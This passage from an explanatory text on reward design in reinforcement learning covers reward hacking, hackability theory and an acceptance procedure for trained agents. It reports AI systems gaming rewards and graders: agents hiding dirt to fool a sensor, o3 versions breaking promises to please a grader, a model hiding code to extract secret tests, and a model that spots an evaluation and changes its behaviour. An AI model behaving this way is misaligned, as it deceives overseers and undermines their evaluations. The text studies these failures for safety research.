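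If almost every answer has an overlap of zero, this remedy brings back the original problem, because the formula also blocks the extra rewards and the model has nothing to learn from. Verma therefore recommends starting with demonstrations, partial credit or easier problems before making the other rewards depend on success.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it only improves reliability, even a perfect reward can't teach a model to solve problems it never solved before training.

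Much of the debate concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Clay and colleagues explain that Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models caught up as k increased. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

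*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains why rarely solved problems are most at risk. The model may settle on a common wrong approach before it samples the rare right one, and then stop producing the right one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites other evidence that training draws on existing abilities, including findings that base models already backtrack and check their work and training mainly teaches them when to do so.

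A model can improve even when its reward contains no information. Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to a model already strong in mathematics, and its maths scores rose when the training prompts were all maths problems. They think training reinforced the model's most common answers, which were often right. The same training cut another model's score on school-level problems from 86% to about 32%.

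By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. This happened both in a set similar to the training problems and in a separate benchmark. The overall pass@256 did not reflect this gain because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. In another experiment, restricting updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

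*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) trained models on just 128 problems that they couldn't initially solve, using a teacher-guided curriculum that works backwards from solutions. Average results on nine benchmarks matched or exceeded those from GRPO training on 2,000 problems. On AIME problems, pass@k improved at every k up to 256. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. This evidence is more indirect, because a new internal feature doesn't establish that the model can solve a new kind of problem.

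Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so some problems that seem unsolvable are just rarely solved. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a result that standard training can't produce outputs that initially have zero probability. But a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so the practical limit is what it samples during training.

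The two sides also study different kinds of training. When training uses only a final reward and problems chosen without regard to difficulty, the evidence mostly suggests that models learn to use their existing abilities better, often with some loss of variety. Training can go further when something else, such as easier problems, hints or well-designed partial credit, helps the model reach its first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues this for curricula. Most of the experiments described here used models with at most eight billion parameters, so they don't show how far the same methods have improved the largest models.

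Even a new ability may be narrower than it looks. In a controlled experiment, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that RLVR could teach a model a valid strategy that achieved high accuracy in training, but the strategy changed and failed on a different distribution of problems. The model was capable enough and hadn't exploited the reward. As with the robot that learned to put cups on white surfaces, the failure didn't show up in the training reward.

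## Judging the trained agent, and judging it again when the learner improves

A reward's best policy is the one that unlimited, perfect training would reach. Real training stops earlier, when the budget runs out or the learning curve flattens, and produces an imperfect policy. The quality of that policy depends partly on how the reward ranks imperfect policies, and a correct reward may rank them badly.

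### Two rewards with the same best policy

Suppose the true reward for the cup task is 1 if the cup ends up on the shelf, 0 if it stays on the table and −2 if it breaks. The training reward is the plain success signal: 1 for the shelf and 0 for anything else. Training might produce any of these policies:

| Policy | On the shelf | On the table | Broken | True return | Training return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
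| Skilled | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rough | 60% | 0% | 40% | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The skilled policy is best under both rewards, so the success signal is correct. But the cautious policy beats the rough one under the true reward and loses to it under the training reward. If training moves the arm from the cautious policy to the rough one and then stops, the training return doubles, but the arm goes from breaking no cups to breaking two in five. More training might have made the arm skilled, but the designer has to judge the arm as it is when the training budget runs out.

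Whether the reward is correct also depends on what the arm can physically do. If its gripper is too imprecise to carry out the skilled policy, and these other two policies are the best it can manage, the same success signal is misspecified.

### Hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of this kind of disagreement. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two rewards. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

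J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the return under one can never lower it under the other. The cautious and rough policies make the two cup rewards hackable. A reward and its potential-shaped version are unhackable because potential-based shaping preserves the full ranking of policies.

Their main result covers the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. In this setting, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

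The proof is short if a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is then best under both, and another is worst under both. A mixture that plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise can achieve any return in between, depending on λ. Suppose another policy matched the λ = 0.3 mixture under the first reward and the λ = 0.6 mixture under the second. The λ = 0.45 mixture would then beat this policy under the first reward and lose to it under the second, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

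Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion, by a longer argument, for policies that cannot make a random choice at the start. The conclusion still holds if we consider only policies close to the best training return, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The result rules out many rewards that look like harmless simplifications. The success signal for the cup scores a cup left on the table the same as a broken one. If the arm had only three policies, always shelving the cup, always leaving it or always breaking it, the signal would tie the last two but never reverse the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. The reversal shown in the table comes from policies that produce a mixture of outcomes, and a half-trained arm almost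 always follows such a policy.

Even without randomness, a designer has to be careful about what to leave out of the reward. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding only the attic is not, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. When the rewarded rooms count equally, leaving rooms out is safe as long as together they are worth no more than one rewarded room.

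### Whether the condition is too strict

Skalse and colleagues define two rewards as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. They call this definition "arguably too strict". Behaviour with a low training return and a high true return hardly matters if training will never find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small differences in true return, or give more weight to policies that training is likely to encounter. They also stress that hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking.

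The objection seems right. Nearly every practical training reward is hackable, so calling a reward hackable doesn't separate good rewards from bad ones. A designer can instead save the policy at regular intervals during training, estimate the return and the true metric for each saved version, and compare the two rankings. For the three cup policies, the rankings disagree on one of the three pairs, so the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient described earlier is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

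But this check covers only the policies training has reached so far. Skalse and colleagues warn that simple behaviour early in training may do well on the true reward, which can lead people to trust a training reward that later fails.

### How a weak learner hides a flaw

A flaw in a reward can go unnoticed when the agent has learned little, as happened with the reward for the cup's height while the arm was untrained. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of what happens as the learner improves. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on them and measured the results with the true reward.

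| Environment | Flaw in the training reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | |
| | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic rules | Too little weight on health | No | |
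| | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
| | Survival with little shooting, in place of the score | No | |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In the five cases marked "yes", larger networks tended to earn more training reward and less true reward. They also tried three other changes. Training for longer on Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Letting the traffic agent control acceleration more precisely left the training reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic agent better information, also slightly reduced the true reward.

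The clearest case is a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the training reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the traffic a little, while those with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows why stopping can raise the reward. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds to cover a kilometre. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 28 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 26.7. But if the stationary car waits for five minutes, the average time to cover the kilometre rises to at least 48 seconds. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen the car merge sensibly and accepted the reward.

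Pan and colleagues call the sudden falls phase transitions. Below some network size the agent behaves acceptably, and above it the agent behaves quite differently, so a smooth trend across smaller networks gives little warning. In most of the environments, episodes with a higher training reward also tended to have a higher true reward, but this correlation didn't help much because it was present even where hacking occurred.

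*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers a possible reason for such jumps. In its theory, training moves from simple policies with poor returns to complex policies with better ones, and it reports sudden improvements of this kind in a grid world. If the reward is flawed and the next, more complex policy exploits the flaw, the designer may see nothing wrong until the agent learns that policy.

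Pan and colleagues chose the reward flaws themselves, and their networks were very small by current standards. Four of the nine flaws did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, larger networks trained to survive without shooting flew better and so scored more points. A stronger learner makes a hidden flaw more likely to matter, but it can also do the intended task better.

Even a weak learner can sometimes exploit a flawed reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small grid where a robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The training reward depends on how many squares a cheap sensor registers as clean, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Hiding dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long sequence of actions. A simple DQN agent ended with 23 of a possible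 24 squares registered as clean and no deliveries.

Osei then added a penalty for each piece of dirt that the robot hid or was still carrying at the end. The new agent also reached 23 clean-looking squares, but it delivered two of the four pieces. It rarely discovered a delivery by chance, so half of each training batch came from demonstrations. When an earlier version of the program overwrote the demonstrations, the agent's true performance fell back towards its old level. The penalty closed the loophole, but this learner still needed demonstrations to learn to deliver the dirt. Osei tested only one layout, so the result doesn't show how well the repair would work on others.

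### When training teaches a model to please its grader

The agents in these experiments found flaws by trial and error. A language model may also recognise that it is being graded and reason about what the grader checks. The test of OpenAI's o3 described earlier measured how this tendency changed during a training run. Højmark and colleagues further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, to give them opposite beliefs. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

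Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it also kept its promise more often than the early version did. The late version could therefore have appeared more honest on a test that both versions believed was grading their honesty.

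Højmark and colleagues also tested four versions of the model with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 kinds of task. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the conflict was between two of those three, the results changed little during training, so the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, but mixed on two other kinds of task.

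These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the results are evidence about what this kind of training can do, not about how often the released o3 broke promises. The same applies to two other models that Højmark and colleagues tested after further training had taught them to cheat. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

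One proposed explanation is that training on many different tasks favours habits that work in all of them. The equation for the ten-press lock gives a rough version of this argument. It showed that behaviour with a starting probability of p₀ needs about 1/p₀ updates to become common. Suppose each training environment has its own trick, which the model tries once in 100 attempts, and that once in 1,000 attempts the model works out what the grader checks and does that. Both earn the full reward. Each trick needs about 100 updates in its own environment. The general habit needs about 1,000 updates in total, if practice in one environment carries over to the rest. With five environments, the tricks become common after about 500 updates in total, before the general habit does. With 20, the tricks would need about 2,000, so the general habit becomes common first.

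*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. But varied training tasks are also the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, such as when the arm learned to put cups on white surfaces. A designer who adds them for that reason may make grader-pleasing more likely, if the toy model is a good guide to real training.

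*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. A framework like this could help a developer find the cause of a bad habit during training, but they would still have to test the finished model to learn how often the habit appears.

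Testing a finished model gives direct evidence of how it behaves on the tested tasks, but doesn't identify the cause. Højmark and colleagues cite a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. A model may cheat like this because it reasons about graders in general, or because it has learned a narrow trick such as skipping difficult tests.

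### An acceptance procedure

Before accepting a trained agent, a designer can combine these lessons into five steps:

1. Measure the true metric on episodes that played no part in training or in choosing between policies.
2. Compare the agent's return and metric with those of the last accepted agent. If the return has risen and the metric has fallen, reject the new agent.
3. Watch the highest-reward episodes and a random sample of the rest, and count each kind of failure.
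4. Test the agent in harder layouts than those used in training.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 whenever the algorithm, the model, the training budget or the reward changes.

Step 1 matters because the training reward may not distinguish a good agent from a bad one. Osei's two agents both made 23 squares look clean, and only the number of deliveries showed the difference between them. Once a designer has used the metric to choose among many policies, it is no longer an independent check, so the final decision needs fresh episodes.

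For step 3, suppose an agent cheats in 2% of 1,000 episodes. A random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20 cheats. If cheating scores higher than honest work, the 50 highest-scoring episodes will include all 20. When both score the same, as in Osei's grid, sorting by reward doesn't help and the designer needs the random sample. The designer also needs to count each kind of failure separately, because successes and a particular failure can increase together, as they did with the arm that opened the wrong drawer.

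With language models, there may be too many episodes to read. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first two rewards scored each investigation separately, and the model learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then rewarded the better of two investigations and included some targets with nothing to find, to discourage false alarms. To see what the auditors had learned, they used a program to summarise 81,000 transcripts and group them into 14 strategies. A designer can read a few transcripts from each group and watch for strategies that become more common during training.

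Step 4 is necessary because many rewards in the expert study worked in the easiest layout but failed in a harder one. If the agent fails in a harder layout, comparing its return with the metric helps distinguish a learning problem from a faulty reward, as it does after a failed training run.

The repeat in step 5 applies even when the reward hasn't changed, because an agent with a larger network or a longer training run may find a flaw that the old agent missed. The designer can look for such flaws in advance by training a test agent well beyond the planned budget, or by starting some episodes in states where a flaw would be easy to exploit. For example, with the height reward, an arm that starts with the cup already in the air can earn the full reward by staying still. Neither method guarantees that a much stronger learner won't find another flaw.

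Comparing a new agent's actions with those of a trusted older one is not a reliable substitute. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that do this. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do half the time. The best result was 89%, but every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task.

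A language model can also recognise that it is taking the acceptance test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 took a conflict between the grader and the user to be a test and wrote its code in the style users preferred. The designer should therefore include ordinary tasks with no sign of a grader and check the results afterwards using records the model couldn't see or change.
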